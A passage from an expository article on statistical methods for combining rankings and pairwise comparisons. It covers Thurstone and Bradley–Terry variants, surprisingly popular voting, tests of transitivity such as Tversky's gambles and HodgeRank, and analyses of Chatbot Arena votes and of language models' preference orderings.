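The Thurstone model's consensus rankings were usually better than Borda's, including on all four prediction tasks, but only slightly, and Lee and colleagues call this evidence "far from definitive". Both methods typically beat 80% to 90% of the individual judges. Lee and colleagues also expect that a Borda count would do about as well as the model if it gave more weight to judges whose rankings are close to the consensus. The 2009 and 2014 results aren't fully independent, because one of the four experiments in the 2014 paper has the same questions and number of students as the 2009 study.

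Giving each judge a single spread is also a simplification, because a judge can know some items better than others. Many of the students knew that Lincoln was the 16th president but were much less sure about the presidents on either side. Montgomery found something similar when 50 people marked the locations of 48 US cities on a map. Letting skill vary from person to person made the combined estimates more accurate, and letting each person's skill also vary from city to city improved them a little further. People's self-reported familiarity with the cities did not explain which ones they placed well.

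### Letting judges leave items out

Judges who know only some of the items can rank just those. Montgomery made a small change to the 2014 model to handle such partial rankings, in work also published as *The wisdom of the crowd with partial rankings* (2024). In the extended model, a judge who ranks New York, Dallas and Houston draws values for only those three cities. The ranking affects the means of other cities only indirectly, through judges who compared them with these three.

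Montgomery ran two experiments and compared the results with those from Lee and colleagues' complete rankings. In one experiment the researcher chose which items each judge ranked, and in the other the judges chose for themselves and were told to include only items they were confident they could order.

| Task | Items each judge ranked | Judges | Wrong pairs in the consensus | Correlation of spread with error |
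|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cities by population | All ten | 142 | 8 of 45 | 0.79 |
| 10 cities by population | Six, assigned | 62 | 9 of 45 | 0.70 |
| 10 cities by population | Chosen by the judge | 194 | 7 of 45 | 0.70 |
| 44 presidents by date | All 44 | 26 | 37 of 946 | 0.95 |
| 44 presidents by date | All 44, in separate groups | 62 | 55 of 946 | 0.79 |
| 44 presidents by date | Chosen by the judge | 194 | 2 of 946 | 0.85 |

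In the last row, only eight of the 194 students ranked all 44 presidents, and the median student ranked 14, yet together they produced an almost perfect order. Leaving out the guesses probably helped. But this study also had more than seven times as many students as the complete-ranking study, and Montgomery notes that this may explain some or all of the improvement. For the cities, where the groups were closer in size, letting people choose which items to rank made little difference.

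The poor result for assigned groups of presidents may come from how the groups were formed. Some judges ranked the presidents within seven historical periods, and others ranked them within three party groups. A judge who ranks the founding fathers and the post-war presidents separately gives no evidence about which group came first, so all the evidence about the order of the periods had to come from the judges who worked by party.

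### Unreliable, contrary and differently minded judges

*Bayesian Analysis of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (Li, Yi and Liu, 2016) reviews a wider family of Thurstone models for rankers who vary in quality or hold different opinions. In the version with one spread per judge, a judge with an enormous spread is in effect guessing at random, but no judge can do worse than chance, and nearly all judges get very easy pairs right.

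Crowd-BT, a variant of Bradley–Terry for paid online workers, drops both restrictions. Xi Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2013 in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. Each judge has a reliability η between 0 and 1. With probability η the judge answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and otherwise gives the opposite answer:

P(judge k picks A over B) = η_k × P(A beats B) + (1 − η_k) × P(B beats A)

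If A beats B 80% of the time under Bradley–Terry, a judge with η = 0.9 picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A judge with η = 0.5 picks A half the time, whatever the items. A judge with η = 0.1, who may have misread the question and be picking the worse item, picks A 26% of the time. That judge's votes count as evidence for the opposite answer, so they are as useful as the 0.9 judge's. However far apart two items are, a judge with η = 0.9 gets them wrong at least 10% of the time, so the model suits workers who sometimes click without looking.

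Neither a spread nor a reliability can describe a judge who is careful but values different things. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give each judge a full set of Bradley–Terry scores and split them into two parts:

judge k's score for item i = γ_k × μ_i + (judge k's lasting disagreement about item i)

Here μ_i is the item's consensus score, and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity, or how strongly the judge's answers follow the consensus. The disagreement part describes patterns that persist however often the judge repeats the comparison. It averages to zero across the judges, so when sensitivity averages 1, the consensus score is the average of the judges' scores.

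In their example, three judges compare three pieces of code. A is correct but terse, B is well presented but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The first judge is a programming expert and the other two are generalists.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's scores | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus scores | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The expert picks A over B 62% of the time and each of the two generalists does so 15% of the time, which averages 31%. A pooled Bradley–Terry model therefore puts B first, and collecting more comparisons reduces the uncertainty in that order. Estimating each judge's sensitivity doesn't help, because all three have a sensitivity of 1. The new model reports the expert's different order separately, so a researcher can see how the panel is split.

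But this model's consensus is still B > A > C, the generalists' order. The model can show that one judge consistently disagrees, but the researcher needs other information to know that this judge is the one who can spot a bug. Separating the parts also takes a lot of data, because each judge must make enough comparisons to link all the items. On four real data sets from language-model evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that their method predicted unseen comparisons better than pooling or sensitivity alone.

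### When most judges make the same mistake

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of knowledge. In the five-judge example, judges 1 and 2 each had a 92% chance of being informed because their rankings matched. If both had read the same mistaken web page, their rankings would also have matched, and the model would have given them as much weight. A judge who knew the correct order would have looked like a guesser. Weighting by agreement can therefore do more harm than weighting judges equally, because it reduces the influence of the people who could correct the error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a common misperception would violate their assumption that all judges share a single order.

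In Crowd-BT, reversing the order of all the items and replacing every judge's η with 1 − η leaves the probability of every possible vote unchanged. The votes therefore fit "most judges are reliable and A is best" exactly as well as "most judges are contrary and A is worst". Researchers choose between the two by assuming in advance that most judges do better than chance. If that assumption is false, more votes won't help, and researchers need a different kind of information.

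In surprisingly popular voting, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy introduced in 2017, each judge gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The rule then picks the answer that is more common than the judges predicted, even if it is a minority answer.

In a 2021 study of how well online workers could rank countries, films and paintings, Hosseini and colleagues explain the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes. Suppose 60% answer yes and expect 90% of people to say the same. The other 40% answer no, but they know the mistake is common and expect 60% of people to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, which leaves 22% for no. Since no actually gets 40% of the votes, it is more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it.

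The rule doesn't simply favor minorities. In a second example, judges decide whether A or B ranks higher, and misleading evidence leads most of them to vote for B whichever is higher. The share voting for A is 40% if A is really higher and 30% if B is. The judges know these percentages and initially give A a 40% chance of being higher.

| | A is really higher | B is really higher |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who vote for A | 40% | 30% |
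| Average prediction of that share | 34.1% | 34.0% |
| Majority picks | B | B |
| Surprisingly popular answer | A | B |

A judge who votes for A predicts that 34.7% of people will vote for A, and a judge who votes for B predicts that 33.6% will. The actual share is either 30% or 40%, depending on which situation is real. Nobody knows which it is, so every prediction falls between the two. Comparing the actual share with the average prediction shows which situation is real.

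This works only if an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and if the judges have a good idea of how others will vote. It can also take many judges. In the second example, the gap between 40% and 34.1% is so small that it takes about 185 judges to have a 95% chance of picking A when A is higher. The method applies only to questions with a true answer. If friends are choosing a restaurant, they have no reason to override the majority just because more of them like Thai food than expected.

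### Surprisingly popular rankings

Four items have 24 possible orders, and few people could say what percentage of others will choose each one. Hosseini and colleagues therefore asked judges for an easier prediction. In the most detailed version, each judge submits their own ranking and the ranking they expect to be most common. The method then splits both rankings into pairs of items and applies the two-option rule to each pair.

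The rule needs percentages, so the method converts these predictions into numbers using two settings, α and β, chosen by the researcher. Each number is the predicted share of people who rank A above B. For a judge who ranks A above B, it is α if the judge expects most people to agree and 1 − α otherwise. For a judge who ranks B above A, it is β if the judge expects most people to agree and 1 − β otherwise. In the example where 40% of judges vote for A and everyone expects B to win, settings of α = 0.65 and β = 0.4 give an average prediction of 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.38. The actual share is higher, at 0.40, so the method correctly puts A first.

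These settings can change which item the method puts first. When everyone expects B > A to be the common answer, the method puts A first if its share of the votes exceeds β/(α + β), which is 38% with the settings above. With α = 0.55 and β = 0.1, this threshold falls to 15%, and the method would put A first even in the case where B is really higher and 30% of judges vote for A. Hosseini and colleagues chose the settings using the correct answers to 15 of their 60 questions, so their version does need an answer key for some questions.

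On the other 45 questions, the workers' own rankings and their predictions were each about as accurate as guesses, but combining the two produced significantly better rankings. The method beat six ordinary voting rules, including Borda and plurality, even though those rules used three times as many rankings. A detailed prediction was also more useful than a detailed vote. Asking for a top choice and a predicted ranking gave better results than asking for a full ranking and a predicted top choice.

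Longer lists need another step, because few people will rank 36 items, let alone predict how others will. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, recruited 432 Mechanical Turk workers and used three sets of 36 items (countries, films and paintings). Each question showed only five items from a set. Their Partial-SP method uses the predictions to correct the order within each group of five, then merges the groups with an ordinary voting rule. Their other method, Aggregated-SP, merges the votes first and then applies the predictions.

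The researchers compared both methods with Borda, Copeland, maximin and Schulze, a rule that compares items through chains of head-to-head majorities. Partial-SP's rankings were significantly closer to the true order than all four rules' rankings. Aggregated-SP beat every rule except Schulze, which matched it. Partial-SP's advantage was largest on the paintings, whose prices few workers would know. When workers only named their top two of the five items and the two they expected others to name, without ranking either pair, Partial-SP did about as well as with full rankings.

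The way the researchers chose the groups of five limits how far these results apply in practice. The items in each group were exactly six places apart in the true order, for example those in places 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25. Only 84 of the 630 possible pairs appeared together, and neighbours in the true order, such as the items in places 1 and 2, were never compared, even indirectly. The method could place both of those items near the top only because each came first in a group that the researchers had spaced evenly using the correct answers. This helped all the rules alike, so the comparison between them is fair, but a researcher who doesn't know the true order couldn't build such groups.

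It is also unclear how often the majority in these experiments was misled rather than ignorant. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan found that a mixture of two Mallows models with the same reference ranking reproduced the workers' behavior well. Fewer than 20% of the workers were experts, who ranked accurately but expected others to be wrong, and the rest were very noisy. But even the noisy judges in such a mixture are slightly more likely to order a pair correctly than not, so an ordinary vote would also find the true order if the crowd were large enough. If this model is right, the predictions mainly make a small crowd more accurate, which is valuable but different from overturning a false belief like the one about Philadelphia.

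### Judges who see an earlier ranking

Researchers usually keep judges apart so that errors can't spread between them. But communication can also spread knowledge, and Miller and Steyvers (2011), in *The Wisdom of Crowds with Communication*, tested which effect was stronger.

They gave 172 students the 17 ordering questions from the 2009 study. On about half of the questions, each student started from a randomly ordered list. On the others, the student started from the previous student's final answer. The student knew that at least one other person had already sorted this list, and could change as much or as little of it as they liked. The researchers then used the Borda count to combine all the answers to each question.

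| Average number of wrong pairs out of 45 | Independent | Starting from the previous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual student | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Borda ranking of all students | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Last student in the chain | – | 7.1 |

Individual students improved a great deal, as expected, because they had help. More surprisingly, the Borda ranking also improved, although the answers were no longer independent. Adding students brought little further benefit after about 10 in the chains, compared with about 15 among the independent students.

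The evidence that the Borda ranking improved is fairly weak, however. The ranking got better on 11 questions, worse on four and stayed the same on two, a split that would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Two questions, on Super Bowl appearances and the Ten Commandments, account for 14 of the 20 pairs gained in total. The students always did the independent questions first, so practice may have helped them on the rest.

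Miller and Steyvers explain the benefit by differences in what people know. One student can place Lincoln and another can place Truman, and each can correct one item while leaving the others where they were. In one chain on ten presidents, the 76th student's answer had nine wrong pairs and the 80th student's had two. Their model treats each student as averaging their own impression of an item with the previous student's, giving more weight to the more certain one:

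combined value = (x_own/σ²_own + x_previous/σ²_previous) / (1/σ²_own + 1/σ²_previous)

If a student's own impression is 10 with a spread of 1, and the previous student's is 4 with a spread of 2, the combined value is (10 + 1)/(1 + 0.25) = 8.8. A student who knows nothing about an item has a very large spread and leaves the previous student's value almost unchanged. Simulated students who followed this rule also produced better Borda rankings than those who ranked independently.

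The chains didn't settle on the right answer. They sometimes reached a good order and then lost it, because later students couldn't tell that it was good. For book release dates, the Borda ranking went from five wrong pairs to seven. Some of the books had become films, and Miller and Steyvers suggest that some students ordered them by the book's date and others by the film's, and so kept undoing one another's changes.

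Chains also make it much harder to infer skill from agreement. A student who submits the list unchanged agrees perfectly with the previous student but adds no knowledge. Under the model with one spread per judge, the two matching lists would count as strong evidence that both students are experts, and a series of students who change nothing could outweigh everyone else. Researchers who let judges see earlier answers need to record what each judge started from, so they can give credit for the changes rather than for the finished list.

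## Inconsistent comparisons: error, cycles or several orders at once

Methods that estimate a judge's skill assume that the judge has some order in mind, however roughly. Comparisons collected one pair at a time can contradict any such order, and researchers use the word "inconsistent" for three different situations:

- A changed answer: a judge picks coffee over tea on Monday and tea over coffee on Tuesday.
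- An individual cycle: a judge picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee.
- A pooled cycle: the majority verdicts of a group form a cycle although each member has a consistent order, as in Condorcet's three-judge example.

More repetitions average out careless changes of answer, while a cycle in the pooled data may call for dividing the judges into groups. A stable cycle in one judge's answers is the most serious, because no set of scores can represent that judge's preferences. Each of these situations can produce data that look like the others.

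### Counting circular triads

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a standard measure of individual inconsistency in 1940. A judge compares every pair of items once, and the researcher counts the circular triads, which are sets of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. The count needs only each item's number of wins. If three items don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two, so an item with a wins heads a(a − 1)/2 of the non-circular triads. For n items, therefore,

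circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − (sum over items of a(a − 1)/2)

Suppose five items have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Of the 10 sets of three, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 are non-circular, so 2 are circular triads. Five items can have at most 5 circular triads, so Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A judge who chose at random would average 2.5 circular triads, because each set of three would have a one in four chance of forming a cycle.

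A judge with a firm order can also produce circular triads by mistake. If the judge orders each pair correctly with probability p, three given items form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). That is 9% for a judge who gets one comparison in ten wrong and, as in the earlier Mallows example, 21% for one who gets three in ten wrong. A moderate number of circular triads is therefore no evidence of cyclic preferences.

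The number of circular triads is also a poor measure of how far a judge is from having a consistent order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example with 102 items numbered from 0 to 101. Two judges each prefer the higher number in every pair but one, so reversing a single choice would make either judge consistent. The first judge prefers 0 to 2, which creates one circular triad. The second prefers 0 to 101, which creates 100.

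Cycle rates from different studies are also hard to compare because studies can differ in which triples they count. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, asked three older language models to compare long answers to questions, and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They left out triples in which one answer had already won both of its comparisons, since no cycle is then possible. The 25% benchmark for random choice therefore doesn't apply to these rates.

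### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

To separate errors from cycles, researchers ask the same questions many times and measure how often a judge or group picks each item. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Okahara and colleagues set out the three usual conditions, which differ in how often A must then beat C.

| Condition | A must beat C at least | If A beats B 70% and B beats C 60% of the time |
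|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Half the time | 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | As often as the lower of the two rates | 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | As often as the higher of the two rates | 70% |

Weak transitivity holds exactly when the majority verdicts form a single order, with ties allowed. Every standard model except the Normal RUM implies the strong condition, so these models can fit badly even when the majority order is clear.

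### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for people who violated even the weak condition. He started from a decision rule that seems sensible but produces cycles. An employer hires the applicant with the higher IQ unless the two scores are within 3 points, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 122 and four years, and Z has 124 and two years. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z on experience, but Z to X on IQ. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

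For the main experiment, Tversky designed five gambles that would tempt people to use such a rule.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

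Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky mixed in choices between other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%.

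Six of the eight students violated weak transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violations were significant at the 0.05 level for five of them under Tversky's test. Afterwards, one student described the rule almost exactly but, when asked, thought it probably could not lead to intransitive choices.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between fictional college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen showed the pattern in a first session, and Tversky built new sets of five applicants for them, based on how large a difference in intellectual ability each student seemed to ignore. In the main session, 30.7% of triples were intransitive. Tversky calculated that 19.9% would be expected if the students satisfied weak transitivity and 30.2% if they followed the rule.

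Because Tversky selected the participants, these experiments can't show how common cycles are. He acknowledged this and wanted only to find out whether reliable cycles could be produced.

### Consistent orders that change from day to day

Tversky counted a person as preferring A to B if they picked A more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this treats one person's repeated choices like the votes of a group, so it can create a cycle just as majority voting can.

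Their example is a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two suggested places. On Mondays the professor teaches beside A, and the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term the professor picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This violates weak transitivity, even though each day's choices follow a consistent order.

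Regenwetter and colleagues therefore assume that a person's order can vary from one occasion to the next, as long as it is consistent on each occasion. They call this a mixture model. Whenever someone's current order has A above B and B above C, it also has A above C. The first two must hold together on at least P(A > B) + P(B > C) − 1 of occasions, so

P(A > B) + P(B > C) − P(A > C) ≤ 1

This condition is called the triangle inequality. A second professor violates it by picking A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. Any mixture of consistent orders that matched the first two figures would put A above C at least 80% of the time.

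| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First professor | 67% | 67% | 33% | Violated | Satisfied (total 1.0) |
| Second professor | 90% | 90% | 70% | Satisfied | Violated (total 1.1) |

When people must always pick one of the two items, and there are no more than five items, a mixture of orders can reproduce the rates if and only if all the triangle inequalities hold. Tversky's five gambles give 20 of these inequalities. The choices of the student described above violate some of them. For example, the rates for a over c, c over e and a over e give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But each rate comes from only 20 choices, so the standard error of this total is about 0.17, and an excess of 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

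The two sides also disagree about the significance tests. Tversky compared a likelihood ratio with the usual chi-square distribution, which is generally wrong when the hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting rates lie on their boundary, for instance at exactly one half. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution and found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Few later writers noticed this, and Regenwetter and colleagues counted at least 110 studies since 1985 that cite Tversky as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but the models it compared did not include a mixture of orders.

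Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities on 107 data sets in which the choices came from many people. Twelve had rates outside the permitted range, but only four of these violations were significant at the 0.05 level, about as many as chance would produce. They put little weight on these results because some studies let people go back and change their answers, so the choices may not have been independent. But they reached the same overall conclusion after including studies in which individuals chose repeatedly. Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have also failed to reproduce the intransitive pattern, according to a review of the dispute in *Risky decision making*.

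The triangle inequalities can't rule out individual cycles, however. Suppose a judge follows a true cycle on a third of occasions, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and tosses a coin for every choice on the rest. This judge picks A over B with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and the other two rates are also 2/3. The first professor has the same rates, so the rates alone can't distinguish the two. Asking all three questions on the same day would distinguish them, because the professor would never give a cyclic set of answers and the other judge would give one about half the time.

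Violating the inequalities doesn't prove that a judge has a cycle either. The second professor may always prefer A to B to C but make mistakes 10% of the time on each of the first two comparisons and 30% of the time on the third. *Testing Transitivity* (2021) distinguishes four possible causes of the same violations: random error, changing preferences, differences between people and true intransitivity. To separate them, researchers have to repeat questions both close together, to measure errors, and on different days, to detect changes of preference.

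Tversky's choice rates are therefore weak evidence of stable individual cycles. The student's description of the rule is better evidence, because anyone who followed it would have cyclic preferences on every occasion. But people do not always describe accurately how they choose, and this description came from a single student.

### How strong transitivity can fail with a single order

A violation of strong transitivity proves much less than a violation of the weak condition. It doesn't even require more than one order or a majority cycle, as an extreme case of the Normal RUM makes clear:

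| Item | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 |

The model's formula for pairwise rates gives:

- A over B: Φ(0.5/√(3² + 0.1²)) = 0.57
- B over C: Φ(0.5/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) = 0.9998
- A over C: Φ(1/√(3² + 0.1²)) = 0.63

Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 99.98% of the time, but A does so only 63% of the time. The means still give one clear order, A > B > C. Every majority agrees with that order, and every individual ranking drawn from the model is consistent.

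With sushi, for example, A could be sea urchin, which divides opinion, B a fresh cucumber roll, and C a slightly stale one. Nearly everyone prefers B to C, but few people are so close to indifferent between sea urchin and cucumber roll that a little staleness changes their choice.

The Normal RUM does always satisfy moderate transitivity. The rate at which A beats C depends on the gap between their means divided by the spread of the difference between their values. The gap is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, while the spread is no larger than the sum of the corresponding spreads. The ratio for A and C therefore can't be lower than both of the others. Violating each condition rules out a different set of models:

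| Violated condition | Models ruled out | Explanations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce, Mallows, Thurstone with equal dispersions | Unequal noise, errors that vary from pair to pair, several orders, individual cycles |
| Moderate transitivity | Those four and the Normal RUM | Errors that vary from pair to pair, several orders, individual cycles |
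| Weak transitivity | The same five models | Several orders, individual cycles |
| Triangle inequality | All mixtures of consistent orders, if judges make no further errors | Errors that vary from pair to pair, individual cycles |

### Fitting several orders

If the judges fall into groups with different orders, a researcher can fit a mixture. In a mixture of Mallows models, each group has its own reference ranking. In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each group has its own scores, and the rate at which A beats B is the average over the groups, weighted by their sizes:

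P(A beats B) = sum over groups k of π_k / (1 + e^−(u_Ak − u_Bk))

Here π_k is the share of judgments from group k, and u_Ak is A's score in that group. Suppose 70% of judges give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 30% give them −2, 1 and 0.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Smaller group | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Everyone | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

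Each group satisfies strong transitivity, but the combined rates violate it because A beats C less often than B beats C. As with sea urchin, the pairwise rates alone may not distinguish two opposed groups from one group with a wide spread of opinion.

A researcher can tell these explanations apart only with several judgments from each judge and a record of who made them. If the judges who prefer B to A also prefer C to A, and the others prefer A both times, there are probably two groups. Without that record, a mixture model has to rely on the pairwise rates and its assumptions about noise. The same problem arises with the data used to train language models.

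### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and a cycle

HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, splits a set of comparisons into a part that a ranking can explain and a part that consists of cycles, without assuming any groups. Suppose 20 judges compare three items. A beats B 15 to 5, B beats C 13 to 7, and A beats C 12 to 8, so the margins are 10, 6 and 4.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, an item's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of items:

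- A: (10 + 4)/3 = 4.67
- B: (−10 + 6)/3 = −1.33
- C: (−6 − 4)/3 = −3.33

The differences between the scores are the ranking part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part.

| Pair | Observed margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B over C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A over C | 4 | 8 | −4 |

The cyclic part is a surplus of four votes for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Adding the margins around the loop and dividing by three gives the same result: (10 + 6 − 4)/3 = 4. The squares of the observed margins add up to 152, of which the ranking part accounts for 104 and the cyclic part for 48, or 32%. These two figures always add up to the total because the scores are the least-squares fit to the margins.

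A cyclic part can appear even when no judge has cyclic preferences. Eight judges with the order A > B > C, four with A > C > B, five with B > C > A and three with C > A > B would produce these votes. The majorities don't form a cycle either, since they all agree with A > B > C.

The size of the cyclic part also depends on the scale. If all 20 judges agreed on A > B > C, every margin would be 20, and the cyclic part would be (20 + 20 − 20)/3 = 6.7, larger than in the divided panel. The cyclic part is zero only when margins add up, so if A beats B by 20 and B beats C by 20, A would have to beat C by 40, which is impossible with 20 judges. Log-odds add up exactly when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, which avoids this problem. Okahara and colleagues use log-odds in their Bayesian version, which also estimates the probability that a set of items satisfies the weak, moderate or strong condition.

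If some pairs were never compared, the cyclic part can include loops of more than three items. For example, judges might compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but neither A with C nor B with D. These comparisons can form a loop of four, but no three of the items were all compared with one another, so there is no set of three to check.

HodgeRank measures inconsistency but doesn't explain it. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) divides the cyclic part among three possible causes: online workers' personal deviations from the common scores, their tendencies to click on one side of the screen, and random noise. The method assumes that most workers have neither a deviation nor a tendency, so it picks out the exceptions. The method predicted new comparisons better than ordinary HodgeRank.

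In one of their examples, workers judged which of two faces was older. The common ranking wrongly placed a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, but one worker whose ranking differed greatly from it got that pair right. Another worker's ranking was close to the reverse of the common one. A researcher would want to remove the second worker, but can't tell which of the two to trust from the size of their deviations alone.

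### Arena votes with a clear winner and an unclear middle

Violations of these conditions also occur in the votes on Chatbot Arena. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked these votes on four tasks.

| Task | One model beats all others | Weak transitivity | Moderate transitivity | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
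| Search | Yes | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Vision | Yes | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Text-to-image | Yes | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The evidence is much stronger for a clear winner than for a cycle. In the text-to-image task, the best of the eight models beat each of the others between 60% and 74% of the time. Three of the other models formed a cycle, in which B beat D by 52% to 48%, D beat C by the same margin, and C beat B by 51% to 49%. A pair needs about 9,600 votes to reduce the 95% margin of error to one percentage point, so a cycle with margins this small could easily be due to chance.

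Strong transitivity is even easier to violate by chance. If B and C are equally good, A should beat both at the same rate. In a sample of votes, one of B and C will nearly always come out slightly ahead, and about half the time that one will do worse against A, which counts as a violation. With eight models there are 56 sets of three, so some violations are likely even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

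Gharat and colleagues also found a clear winner in three further data sets, but with more violations. In these data sets, they required only one comparison per pair of models, so a single vote could create a violation. Across all seven data sets, the best model is fairly certain, but the order of the models in the middle is often uncertain, with or without cycles.

### Several orders in people's and language models' moral choices

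*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether mixtures of orderings could explain violations of strong transitivity in the choices of seven open-weight language models. Each model compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas, so the researchers could fit the same statistical model to human choices.

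The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, using four wordings and presenting the two items in both orders. They compared the violations with those expected from a model in which each item has a single score and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between scores. The violations were significantly larger than expected, even when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately.

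Their mixture model has up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, and adds a chance α_k that a choice from set k is just a coin toss:

P_k(A beats B) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(u_Ak − u_Bk))

The effective number of orders, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), summarizes the result, where π_k is the share of choices that come from set k. It equals 3 when three sets have equal shares and is lower when their shares are unequal. The human Moral Machine choices had shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives about 2.6 effective orders. Choices from the largest set tend to protect children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Choices from the second largest set do roughly the opposite, protecting doctors, executives and people who obey the law.

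For the language models, the effective number of orders on the same task ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figures are less reliable because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orders well but did worse with five, the most it allows.

Several orders don't always reflect several sets of values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B had one order that put Denver 41st out of 50 and two others that put it 3rd. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so all three orders are wrong. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, because the mistakes are concentrated on particular items instead of spread evenly.

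In most cases, the mixture predicted choices between held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral choices, and small or absent for cities and jokes. But the single-order models assumed the same noise for every item. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This is true of the models they consider, which have equal, independent noise, but not of the Normal RUM. Some of the apparent orders may therefore come from items on which a model's choices vary more.

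Their own results suggest that mixtures are not the whole explanation. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had some of the largest violations of strong transitivity in the study, yet the mixture model found only one order. It also found only one order for Gemma 4 31B on the moral choices, though the violations there were smaller. Unequal noise is another possible cause of these violations, and fitting the Normal RUM could test this.

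The mixture model draws an order separately for each comparison and doesn't use information about who made it. The human share of 26% is therefore a share of choices, not of people. It could mean that about a quarter of people consistently protect those of high status, or that most people do so about a quarter of the time.

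## Judgments that depend on the other items

The standard models assume that a judge's view of two items stays the same whatever else is on the list. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested this assumption by adding an item to a set and recording how people's choices among the original items change.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated the assumption in its strictest form in 1959. If S and T are two sets that both contain A and B, Luce's choice axiom requires that

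P(A chosen from S) / P(B chosen from S) = P(A chosen from T) / P(B chosen from T)

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. If a café sells two teas for every coffee, adding juice to the menu can reduce sales of both drinks, but the ratio of teas to coffees must stay the same. Plackett–Luce is the only random utility model that satisfies the axiom.

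For pairs, the axiom implies a product rule:

(odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C) = odds of A over C

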